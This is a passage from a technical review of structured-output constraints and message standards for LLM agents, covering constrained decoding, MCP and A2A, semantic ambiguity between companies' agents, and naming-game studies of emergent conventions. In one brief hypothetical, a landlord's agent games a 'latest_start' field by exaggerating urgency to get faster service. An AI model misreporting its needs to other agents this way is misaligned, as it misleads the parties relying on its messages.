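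Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and argue that enforcement can't hurt if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same. Their proof is short. At each step the software divides the probability of every permitted token by Z, the total probability of all permitted tokens. Z is never more than 1, so this can only raise probabilities. If the correct answer is T tokens long and fits the format, its probability becomes

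P(correct) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

which is at least P(correct).

The measured effect of enforcing a format depends on whether a right answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. Suppose a model starts in prose 60% of the time and is then right in 90% of cases. The other 40% of the time, it starts with a brace and is right in 50% of cases. A program that reads only JSON scores the unconstrained replies at 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, while a reader who accepts either format scores them at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. If the software forces every reply to start with a brace, both scores are 50%. Enforcement therefore raises the program's score by 30 points and lowers the reader's by 24.

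Some of the gains that Nguyen and colleagues measured are of this kind. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on grade-school mathematics when the prompt asked for JSON and 87% when the software enforced it. Their program rejected nearly all of the unenforced replies, and it counted correct JSON as a failure if the model wrapped it in a code fence (the marks that set off code in a chat window). Lee and colleagues looked for the answer in whatever the model wrote, so their comparison is the better guide to reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues' stricter score is the relevant one for a designer whose receiving program also discards fenced JSON.

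### Valid messages and correct messages

Models differ widely in how often they follow the same schema. Nguyen and colleagues asked for a reason and an answer in JSON on a harder last-letter task with eight names. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never produced a reply that parsed, while Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B always did. Size and age don't predict this well, since the newer and much larger Qwen3.5-27B produced valid replies only 82% of the time. SmolLM3-3B's replies were valid 98% of the time but never correct, though it got 14–18% right when it reasoned in free text first.

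Larger commercial models also fail when a schema has detailed rules. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models on a three-step task that limited text length and the characters allowed in identifiers. Each step allowed up to three retries. Of 3,997 attempts, 28% failed. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts per run and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96, where the minimum was three. The most common fault was wrapping the reply in a code fence, but removing the fence fixed only 48% of those replies because the rest also broke another rule. Sometimes the schema fit the data poorly. For example, one GPT-5.6 model turned a street address into the identifier `888_7th_avenue`, which failed because identifiers had to start with a letter.

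A message that passes the format check can still be wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents and transcripts into a given schema. GPT-5.4 produced valid output 99% of the time, but only 80% of its individual values were right and 47% of its objects matched the reference completely. The scoring is strict ("United States" counts as wrong if the reference has "American"), so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

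In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), enforcing a format through constrained decoding seems to have introduced errors. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Its output was valid every time, with or without constrained decoding, but 91.5% of the entries were correct without it and 48% with it. Nearly all the new errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Blocking invalid tokens should not change output that is already valid, so either the constraint also blocked something harmless that the model normally wrote, perhaps its spacing or order of fields, or the two set-ups differed in some other way.

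More often, enforcing a format leaves errors of meaning unchanged. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) found that enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 79–93% to 100% in five small models but couldn't repair a reply that left out a required call. *STAGE* (2026) found that enforcement improved the structure of Qwen3-4B's output but not the values in it, while training the model on the task improved both.

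### Reasoning before filling in the fields

A language model chooses each token based on the text so far, so what it has already written serves as its working space. A schema that puts the answer first leaves no visible working space. Adding a "reasoning" field restores some, but models still tend to write less than they would in free text. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of formatted replies were shorter than the same model's free-text reply to the same question. Correct answers most often became wrong when the format made the reply much shorter or much longer.

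One remedy is to let the model reason first. A designer can make two calls, one for a free answer and one to reformat it, or use a model that reasons in a hidden scratchpad. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a third method, in which the model writes freely and the software starts blocking tokens only after the model produces a chosen trigger token. With this method, the decoder can't distort the reasoning, although the prompt still mentions the format.

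Most of the evidence favours separating reasoning from formatting. In the open-weight models that Lee and colleagues tested, making two calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. Hidden reasoning improved accuracy in 43 and lowered it in 11. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested a similar separation on hard mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 54% when it reasoned inside JSON, 82% when it reasoned first and formatted afterwards, and 89% with no format at all. GPT-4o mini scored 37%, 57% and 60% under the same three conditions.

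Reasoning freely first doesn't help every model. On the four-name task with enforced formats, Nguyen and colleagues found that it raised Llama 3 8B's score from 2% to 71% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 80% to 76%. A second call roughly doubles token use, though the trigger method added fewer than 15 tokens in their tests.

Required formats need particular care with agents that act through tool calls. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to submit its answer as a tool call, the model wrote only the arguments, without any reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. When the tool was optional, the model usually did not use it and scored 57%.

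### How far the effect carries over between models

The table compares ordinary step-by-step answers with answers in JSON that the prompt requested but no software enforced.

| Model | Task | Free text | JSON | Change in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | logic puzzles | 65.4% | 78.9% | +13.5 | Lee and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | competition mathematics | 91.8% | 92.9% | +1.1 | Lee and colleagues |
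| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | competition mathematics, hardest level | 89.3% | 88.7% | −0.6 | Fan |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | AIME, a harder competition | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.3 | Fan |
| Qwen3-8B | competition mathematics | 84.0% | 74.9% | −9.1 | Lee and colleagues |
| GPT-4o mini | competition mathematics, hardest level | 62.3% | 34.3% | −28.0 | Fan |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | competition mathematics, hardest level | 88.7% | 52.5% | −36.2 | Fan |

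Two studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and got opposite results. Lee and colleagues asked it for two fields, reasoning and answer, and allowed 8,192 tokens. Fan asked for an account of the problem, the known values, the approach and every step with a check, under a tighter limit that cut many replies short. A prose prompt asking for the same content scored 81%, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the loss. Running out of tokens doesn't explain GPT-4o mini's 28-point loss, which remained when the token limit was four times as high.

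Fan argues that a format hurts models that are already near their limit on a task. This fits the results on grade-school mathematics, where JSON changed no model's score by more than four points. It fits the results on the hard problems less well, because Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 had almost the same score without the format, but only Haiku's fell sharply with it. The loss for Opus 4.7 was seven of 133 answers, so it is weak evidence about stronger models.

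A required format makes single answers more accurate in some models and less accurate in others, so its effect is not model-agnostic, and the details of the schema can matter as much as the model. A short tag on a simple choice poses little risk to reasoning. When a message reports the result of harder work, it is safer to let the agent reason first and put only the conclusion in the fields, and then to check the values as well as the format. Opus 4.7 is the strongest model in these accuracy tests. Newer models may lose less accuracy, but a designer would have to measure that with the actual schema.

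## Message standards for agents from different makers

In the experiments so far, one team wrote the schema and ran every agent. When agents come from different companies, nobody controls all the prompts, so their makers have to agree on a message format in advance. Developers have been trying to agree on one since the early 1990s, so communication standards are the longest practical trial of message constraints. The early standards were meant to define both what messages mean and how they are formatted, while the current ones mostly define the format.

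### Messages that state their purpose

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a US defence research programme. It draws on speech act theory in philosophy, which treats speaking as a kind of action, such as informing, asking or promising. A KQML message therefore gives the type of act separately from the content, so a receiver can tell a statement from a question before interpreting the content. But KQML defined the acts loosely, so projects developed their own dialects, and agents from different projects could not interpret each other's messages.

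The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, tried to prevent this by defining each act exactly. Its Agent Communication Language, FIPA ACL, has 22 types of act. Here is an "inform" message in its format:

```
(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name depot)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name courier))
  :content "((delivered box017))"
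  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology parcels)
```

The last two fields name the language of the content and the vocabulary, or ontology, that its terms come from.

The standard's text, FIPA (2002), defines "inform" by what the sender believes. Agent i may inform agent j of a statement φ only if

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ).

Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j already believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means that j leans one way without being sure. So the depot (i) must believe that the box has arrived (φ), and it must not think that the courier (j) already has a view on this. The message is intended to make the courier believe it too (Bⱼφ), but the standard doesn't guarantee this. The courier may conclude only that the depot believes the statement and wants the courier to believe it, and whether the courier accepts it depends on trust. A footnote excludes insincere agents from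 the standard's scope.

*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) points out that the vocabulary field is only a label and comes with no procedure for reconciling two vocabularies. An agent that doesn't recognise the label "parcels" can reply "not-understood", the one act that every FIPA agent must support. But neither agent has any reason to send that reply if both recognise the label and define "delivered" differently, for example if one counts a box as delivered when it is on the doorstep and the other requires a signature.

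### Beliefs or commitments

In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that no outsider can check whether an agent meets the conditions on beliefs. A log shows that the depot sent the message, but not whether it believed the box had arrived. Reading the depot's program may not help, since many programs contain nothing that corresponds to a belief, and two programs with identical lists of "beliefs" can still behave differently. If nobody can test compliance, a designer can claim it just by saying so in the documentation.

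Singh also argued that conditions of this kind forbid useful messages. At the end of a negotiation, a seller might say "so the price is $5" to close the deal, although both sides already know the price. The formula above forbids this message because the seller believes the buyer knows the price. Requiring sincerity is also a problem in commerce, where an agent may gain by misleading the other side.

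Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. Suppose a price quote commits a seller to that price for one hour. The seller quotes $5 at 10:00, the buyer accepts at 10:40, and the seller refuses at 10:45. Anyone with the log can see that the seller broke a commitment, without knowing how either agent works. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) continues this approach and treats messages as changes to a set of norms that software can reason about.

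Checking some commitments still requires evidence from outside the log, such as whether a payment cleared. Defining communicative acts by their effects on commitments doesn't require a new message format. Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti defined a library of acts this way and kept its syntax compatible with FIPA's.

There is also a good case for the belief-based approach. FIPA took its definitions largely from Arcol, a language developed at France Télécom. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, which proposed Arcol, argues that agents that reason about beliefs and intentions can hold flexible dialogues, and that designers can add a new service without specifying how it relates to every existing one. For example, a depot agent that knows the effect of "inform" can work out that it should tell the courier about a locked gate, even if no protocol mentions gates. An agent can use commitments to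 track what it owes, but they are less useful for deciding what is worth saying.

Singh accepted that designers could use beliefs to build their own agents, and the sincerity condition suited Arcol's original use in a system that talked to one user. But the objection is hard to answer when agents come from different makers, and language models don't remove it. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) observes that a prompt now takes the place of the named act, and that the same prompt can produce different responses.

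Neither early standard was widely adopted. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) attributes KQML's limited use to its lack of formal definitions, and FIPA's confinement to academic and defence projects to its complicated vocabularies and verbose encodings. Because the two standards had different problems, their history doesn't settle whether defining the meaning of messages in the standard would help.

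### What the current standards fix

Two standards now dominate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) explains that both replace formal definitions of meaning with ordinary web technology and descriptions that a language model interprets.

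A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server publishes a list of tools, each with an input schema. Under the current specification, released on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every request carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. The request's headers also name the method and the tool, so a gateway can route or block a call without reading the message body. If a tool needs a confirmation or a missing value, the server can return "input_required" with its questions, and the client repeats the call with the answers. The specification also covers authorization and version negotiation.

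These rules let a server reject a flight booking that lacks a required date, but like any schema, they can't detect a wrong date.

A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects:

- an agent card, which gives an agent's address, skills and sign-in requirements;
- a task, which has an identifier, a history and a current state;
- a message, which can contain text, files, links or structured data;
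- an artifact, which is whatever the task produced.

A task is in one of nine states, including "working", "input required", "completed" and "failed". The rules about states are strict. For instance, an agent that tries to cancel a finished task gets a named error.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" as a principle, meaning that agents keep their tools, memory, models and plans private. This lets competitors' agents work together without revealing how they are built, but it also limits what anyone can conclude from a task's state. In Ghumare's sample code, the agent doing the work marks its own task "completed" as soon as it has a result, and nothing in the protocol checks the result's quality.

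*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 protocols on transport, format and meaning. Most did well on transport and format, but only a few, such as A2A, had fairly explicit support for asking what a message means, keeping a shared context or verifying an interpretation. The ratings are based on reading specifications, not on tests. MCP was rated as having no support for clarification, which seems too harsh for the current version because a server can ask for missing input. However, the server has to detect that something is missing, and a message can be misunderstood even when every field is filled.

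### One field, two meanings

In the sample "agree" message in FIPA's standard, an agent accepts a delivery job and adds that the order has low priority. The message doesn't specify a vocabulary, so "low" could mean that the agent will deliver tomorrow, or only if nothing else comes up.

Suppose a repair firm's scheduling agent accepts jobs from other companies' agents. Its schema requires a priority of "low", "normal" or "high". At 9:00 a landlord's agent sends:

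`{"job": "lift inspection", "priority": "high"}`

At 9:05 a clinic's agent sends:

`{"job": "vaccine freezer repair", "priority": "high"}`

The landlord's agent marks a request "high" if the work should start today. The clinic's agent uses "high" only for emergencies that need someone within the hour. The firm has one technician, who is free from 9:30, and each job takes two hours. The scheduler treats the two requests as equally urgent and takes the landlord's first because it arrived earlier. The technician reaches the clinic's freezer at 11:30, 85 minutes after the clinic's limit of 10:05.

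No software reports an error. Both messages parse, both values are permitted, and both tasks end as "completed". The scheduler could have used "input required" to ask what "high" meant, but the word seemed clear.

Replacing the word with a time solves this case. If the clinic's agent sends `"latest_start": "10:05"` and the landlord's sends `"latest_start": "17:00"`, the technician can meet both deadlines by repairing the freezer at 9:30 and inspecting the lift at 11:30. Dates, amounts and units are less ambiguous than words like "high", although a time needs a time zone if the agents are in different places.

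A designer could impose this change on every agent within one company, but making it across companies requires an agreement between them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, centres its analysis on this loss of control, in which no organisation can change the whole system alone once several share an environment.

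### Valid messages that agents misunderstand

A message standard helps with malformed messages. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a developer whose entry-point agent sometimes sent incorrect or malformed information to the other agents.

Faults in valid messages are harder to see. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately disrupted communication between agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs. Of the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of a problem. When a message lost part of its content but remained valid, the share rose to 76.2%. A schema that made the lost fields compulsory could have caught some of these cases because the agents lacked information, but it could not have caught the repair firm's mistake, which came from a disagreement about a word.

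One remedy is to let the receiver ask questions. A revised version of Fleming and colleagues' paper compares three ways of handling an unclear request, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the weaker Gemma 4. The receiver either guessed, was allowed to ask a question, or had to judge each field as clear, ambiguous or missing and ask about any that were not clear. In the third case, it also had a schema listing the possible values. The table gives the share of unclear requests each model got right.

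| Task | Model | Guess | May ask | Must check each field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| General-knowledge questions | Gemma 4 | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| Flight requests | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 67% | 72% |
| Flight requests | Gemma 4 | 16% | 75% | 88% |

On the general-knowledge questions, Sonnet averaged 1.10 calls per item when it was free to ask. Since asking takes at least one extra call, it asked about no more than one unclear question in ten. On flight requests, it averaged 2.93 calls. A missing airline is easy to notice, but a question with two readings, or a word like "high", can seem clear to a model that has considered only one reading.

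Compulsory checking beat guessing by 17 points for one model and 13 for the other on the questions, and by 72 points for both on the flights. This effect is closer to model-agnostic than the SIGN tag's, but the evidence comes from only two models, single runs and 57 unclear flight requests. The program that answered the receiver's questions was also always right, and real senders are not always right.

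The schema itself mattered on only one of the tasks. When Fleming and colleagues removed the list of possible values, Sonnet's score on a sample of the unclear questions fell from 51% to 35%, about the same as guessing. Its score on the flight task stayed at 72%. Checking each field was enough for the model to find a missing value, but it needed a list of the possible meanings to detect a second one.

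Another remedy is to test the vocabulary before relying on it. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) reports a test of two small Qwen2.5-3B agents trained to apply six content-moderation labels differently. Both agents labeled the same cases, and only "benign" and "sensitive" were used consistently enough to pass. Restricting the agents to these two labels reduced disagreement from 5.3% to 2.6% on 50 new cases, too few for a precise estimate. But it also removed "harmful" and "escalate", which a moderator can hardly do without. The repair firm could run the same test by giving each customer's agent the same sample jobs and comparing the priorities they assign. Agents that rated the jobs differently could then agree on a definition instead of dropping the word.

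Checking only the final answers can miss a misunderstanding. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) distinguishes inferring the wrong task from doing the right task badly, and allows for a receiver that infers the wrong task but still passes the answer check. If the clinic's request had arrived first, the technician would have repaired the freezer on time, and nobody would have learned that the two customers meant different things by "high".

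### What a standard can guarantee

Standards are much better at some of these jobs than at others.

| Need | What MCP or A2A provides | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Shared syntax, version numbers and named errors | Whether the values are correct |
| Routing | Addresses, tool names and lists of skills | Whether an agent is as capable as its own card says |
| Records | In A2A, task identifiers, states and history | How the receiver interpreted each message |
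| Shared meaning | Descriptions, schemas and a way to ask for input | Whether anyone notices that a question is needed |
| Honesty | Ways to authenticate the parties | Whether what they say is true |
| Good choices | No check on the decision itself | Whether a well-understood, truthful message leads to a sensible action |

Clearer definitions don't make agents honest. Once the landlord's agent learns that an early "latest_start" gets faster service, it can send 10:00 for every job, even when a later start would be fine. Singh's commitments could help. The repair firm could charge extra for a start within the hour, or require the customer to have someone on site to let the technician in. An agent that exaggerated would then have to pay the charge or break a commitment that the firm could check without needing to know what the agent believed.

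## Which name wins when the format is already fixed

A message standard fixes how agents write down a choice but leaves the choice to them. In naming games where every agent already uses the same format, groups nearly always agree on a name. Which name depends on the model, the available names and group size.

### The same format, uneven winners

Agents in Ashery and colleagues' experiment had to give the name before the reason, and the program stopped each reply after six tokens, too few for a reason. So they picked a name without writing any reasoning first, even though the prompt also told them to think step by step. The researchers put the name first so that a model's explanation could not sway its choice.

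With ten names to choose from, groups of 24 agents running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on a name by population round 15. If a population round has as many encounters as agents, as in the team's later work, 15 rounds is about 360 encounters, or 30 per agent. Llama 2 groups took longer. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed, after a similar number of population rounds.

Some of the ten letters used as names won many more runs than others, and the favourites differed between models. The order of the list can't explain this, because the program shuffled it each time. Individual preferences explain part of it. When the list contained the whole alphabet, single Llama 3 agents with empty memories overwhelmingly chose A, and their groups settled on A. On the list of ten, which left out A, single Llama 2 and Claude agents showed no significant preference in their first choice,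 yet groups running on those models still favoured particular letters.

A game with only two names, Q and M, makes the gap between individuals and groups easier to see.

| Model | First choices that were M | Runs that ended on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50%. Llama 3's first choices leaned slightly towards Q, but all 40 of its groups settled on M. The result for Claude is much weaker. Its groups split 26 to 14, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The bias also depended on the names. Llama 3 groups settled on X over Y and on Alice over Bob in all 40 runs, but on F over J in only 24, which could easily be chance.

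### How unbiased first choices lead to a biased group

Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 chooses with each memory an agent is likely to have early in the game. Its average probability of choosing M was 50.8% with no memory, 48.7% after one encounter and 56.3% after two. Only the last figure is statistically distinguishable from an even split.

If a model had no bias, swapping the two letters in its memory would swap its answer. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 chose the name its latest partner had used.

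| First two encounters | Latest partner said M | Latest partner said Q |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, then failure | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Success, then failure | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Failure, then success | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Success, then success | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Some agents say M to a partner who says Q, switch to Q, and then meet a partner who says M. After these two failures, they go back to M 85% of the time. Agents with the opposite history (they said Q, then M, and failed both times) go back to Q only 45% of the time. This difference accounts for nearly four fifths of the group's lean towards M at this stage.

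The lean toward M then reinforces itself. Agents with some experience say M more often, so their partners see it more often and are more likely to match on it. An agent that has just matched almost always repeats the name. Asking the model for its first choice would not reveal this, and forecasting from the second encounter would give the wrong letter, Q.

The effect does not require instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Given two random six-character strings, the untuned version of Llama 3.1 was almost neutral at first, choosing one with a probability of 50.6%. After one encounter, the average probability had risen to 63.0%.

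### Simulating a large group from a table of choices

Running thousands of live agents is expensive. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, avoid most of the cost by extracting a policy from each model, meaning a table that gives the probability of each word for every possible memory. (The lead author, Ariel Flint, also led the earlier study, under the name Ariel Flint Ashery.) The method works like this:

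1. The researchers write the prompt that describes one memory.
2. They read the scores that the model gives to the two allowed words at the point where the name belongs.
3. They turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. In the simulation, each agent looks up the probability for its current memory and draws a word at random.

Step 3 uses the formula

P(i) = e^(wᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ/T),

where wᵢ is the score of word i and T is the temperature, here 0.5. If "her" scores 2.0 and "his" scores 1.5, the agent says "her" 73% of the time.

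With two names, an encounter has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five encounters can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories, which is a manageable number of prompts. Ten names would give about ten billion, so the method suits only very short lists of names.

Extracted policies also avoid the unreadable replies that complicate the SIGN result, because the simulated agents can produce only the two allowed words. In an earlier version of the paper, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared the policies with live replies from Phi-4. The two differed at the 5% significance level for 4 of 64 memories, and chance would produce about three such differences. Live groups of Phi and Llama agents also favoured the same words about as strongly as simulated groups did. But the models had to name a word before giving any reason, so the policies may not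 describe agents that reason first.

The study covers 11 word pairs that earlier research had found sensitive to social bias, and four models that are no longer recent: Phi-4, GPT-4o, Qwen QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. All agents in a group used the same model, and any two could meet. (*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the policies for agents that meet only their neighbours.)

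In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups usually settled on "gay". In the classical naming game, by contrast, if every agent has a fixed bias, interaction can only strengthen it.

The direction of the bias differed between models too. On the pair {her, his}, single agents had nearly identical preferences in all four models, but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his".

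### The mean-field equation

To explain the outcomes in large groups, Flint and colleagues use a mean-field equation, which treats the group as so large that chance averages out. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

The left side is the rate at which that share changes. The term −xₖ stands for the agents that leave state k, because each encounter rewrites an agent's memory. The double sum stands for the agents that enter state k. In it, xᵢxⱼ is the probability that an agent in state i meets one in state j, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that the agent in state i then moves to state k. One unit of time is one encounter per agent, on average.

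Suppose agents remember only their latest encounter and 60% of the words spoken are "her". Two agents then both say "her" in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of encounters. If 30% of agents currently have the memory "we both said her", that share rises at a rate of 0.36 − 0.30 = 0.06. As it rises, agents say "her" more or less often, depending on their policy, which changes the rates again.

The group stops changing when arrivals equal departures for every memory. This is the case when everyone remembers only one word, as long as agents with that memory always repeat it. To find out whether such a consensus would survive a small disturbance, the researchers calculate a number λ, the largest eigenvalue of the equation near that point. In the long run, a small deviation is multiplied by about e^λ in each unit of time, so it dies out if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. The 2025 version gives these values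 for {her, his}:

| Model | Word the groups settle on | λ near "her" | λ near "his" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen QwQ-32B | her | −0.543 | −0.101 |
| Phi-4 | her | −0.933 | −0.553 |
| GPT-4o | his | −0.766 | −0.615 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | his | −0.234 | −0.202 |

All eight values are negative, so with any of these models, a large group that had adopted either word would keep it. The models differ in which word a group settles on when its agents start with empty memories. The speed of recovery near a consensus does not reliably predict which word that will be. Deviations from "her" die out faster than deviations from "his" in all four models, but two of the four settle on "his".

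This suggests that a designer could steer a group without changing the model, by starting the agents with invented memories of successful encounters on the preferred word. The equation predicts that a large Qwen group started this way on "his" would keep it. Ashery and colleagues ran a similar test by starting groups in full agreement on either Q or M. Groups on three of the models kept whichever letter they started on, but Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q soon switched to M. This method would therefore work only for some combinations of model and word. In the 2025 values, both words are stable for all 11 pairs in GPT and Phi groups, but for only two in Llama groups.

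A group may also fail to agree on one name. On {less, more}, both λ values for Llama are positive, and large Llama groups keep using both words.

### The size above which the same word always wins

In small groups, chance partly determines which name wins. If three agents happen to use the same word in their first few encounters, it soon fills all their memories. In a group of a thousand, early accidents mostly cancel out, so the slight bias in the model's policy determines which name wins. When the options were "White" and "African", GPT groups that reached consensus chose "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000.

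Flint and colleagues found a threshold group size for every pair on which groups could agree. Above it, the same word won every run. The threshold was two agents for Llama on {short, tall} and around 10,000 for Qwen on {Black, White}. The simulated groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir's description of the study for City St George's, University of London. Group size can also change the direction of the bias. Llama's bias reversed from "straight" to "gay" only in groups of six or more, so a test on a pair of agents would have missed it.

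Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler model, in which a listener moves part of the way towards each word it receives. The probability that the favoured word wins is approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−mNh/α)),

where N is the number of agents, m is the number of labels in each message, h is the strength of the bias, and α is how far a listener moves each time. Take h = 0.01, which turns an even choice into 50.25% against 49.75%, with α = 0.2 and one label per message. The favoured word then wins 60% of runs with 8 agents, 77% with 24 and more than 99% with 100. On this account the threshold is not a sharp boundary. It is the size at which upsets become too rare to show up in the number of runs that researchers can afford.

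Tanaka also ran live GPT-4o agents that named an object "Dog" or "Cat" without any reward for matching. The winning name varied from run to run with 8 agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800. The formula assumes a fixed bias, so it can explain how a preference strengthens as the group grows but not how one reverses.

### What a schema leaves open

A schema may speed up agreement while the model's bias still determines which name wins. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which varied the schema and the bias together. The SIGN tag raised measured agreement on two small models, but Zhang and Woisetschläger did not report which names won. Both studies led by Flint Ashery recorded the winners, but their reply formats hardly varied.

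Flint and colleagues came closest to testing this directly with a variant in which agents added a short justification to each choice, which then became part of the partner's memory. Neutral agents still produced biased groups, and the bias still grew with group size, so richer messages did not remove the effect. The researchers have not yet established whether reversals occur in this setting. The variant changed the content of the messages but did not vary whether they followed a schema.

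A schema might even strengthen the model's influence on the result. Tanaka's formula multiplies the bias by m, the number of sampled labels in each message, so a format that carries three labels per message would affect the winner as much as tripling the bias would. It would also slow agreement. Tanaka confirmed with GPT-4o that early movement towards agreement slows as messages carry more labels, but used labels chosen to be neutral, so the predicted effect on the winner is untested.

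Suppose two companies adopt the same schema, with a status field that accepts "done" or "closed". One runs its agents on GPT-4o and the other on Qwen. The first company's agents could all settle on "done" and the second's on "closed". Every message would be valid, so nobody would notice the difference until the two systems had to share records. Replacing the model in one company could also change its convention. Neither of Flint Ashery's studies tested groups that mix models, so it is hard to predict which word would win if the two companies' agents started to talk to each other.

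A designer who cares which word wins can allow only that word in the schema, which turns the convention into a rule. If the choice has to stay open, the designer can find the likely winner with little compute by extracting the model's policy and simulating the group at its intended size, provided the list of words is short and the provider reveals the model's probabilities.

### The training-data objection

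Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that Ashery and colleagues may have observed models recalling their training data rather than forming new conventions. That data probably includes research on coordination games, so a model that recognises the game may simply act as the players in that research do.

Barrie and Törnberg gave the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move is after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a successful player should repeat its choice. Fewer correctly predicted the convergence. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the options would help, because a model could still recognise the structure, and suggest that a convincing test would need an entirely new game.

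They also object that the simulation code discards other names after a match, which would make repetition trivial. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends this kind of rule as a standard part of the naming game. Later work by Flint and colleagues gives a stronger answer because its simulated agents have no rule that discards names. They only add the newest encounter to their memory and drop the oldest, and their groups still agree and still show bias.

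In its reply, the team argues that recall does not explain the results. When the team asked models whether they faced one player or a whole population, they always answered one player, so they were not recognising the population experiments in the literature. If agents kept the first name that worked, as the models recommend, different pairs would keep different names and the group would never agree. No textbook specifies which of two equivalent names should win. Committed minorities could also overturn a consensus, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q unprompted. Neither result fits a player that simply repeats a winning move.

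The objection is strongest for agreement itself. Repeating a name after a success and usually switching after a failure is an obvious strategy that a model could have learned from any account of coordination games. This strategy can produce consensus among randomly paired agents, as long as one of two mismatched agents sometimes keeps its name. If both switch, they merely swap names. The point about locking in shows only that agents do not follow their own advice rigidly.

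Recall is a much poorer explanation of which name wins. It is hard to see what training text would make Llama 3 prefer M to Q only after several encounters, and biased winners also appeared when the names were random strings. Training surely shapes these preferences in a broader sense, as Flint and colleagues accept, but this gives a designer more reason to expect different winners from different models under the same schema.

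### Whether a predictable winner is still a norm

If the same word wins every time, the group's history no longer seems to matter. Anagnou and Salge (November 2026) conclude that such a result is not a norm, because they require that repeated runs can end differently. They also test whether behaviour becomes more uniform across the group and whether the pattern depends, now or in the group's past, on agents' ability to reward or penalise one another.

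The ten-name game passes all three tests, but it passes the repeated-runs test only weakly because some letters win so often. A large group in Flint and colleagues' simulations fails the repeated-runs test. Anagnou and Salge call this social scaffolding, meaning that the agents maintain the pattern by reacting to one another, but the way they interact allows only one outcome. A large Qwen group that started with "his" would keep it, but this doesn't change the result because no group reaches "his" from empty memories. Whether a shared word counts as a norm therefore depends on the number of agents, the model and the words on offer.

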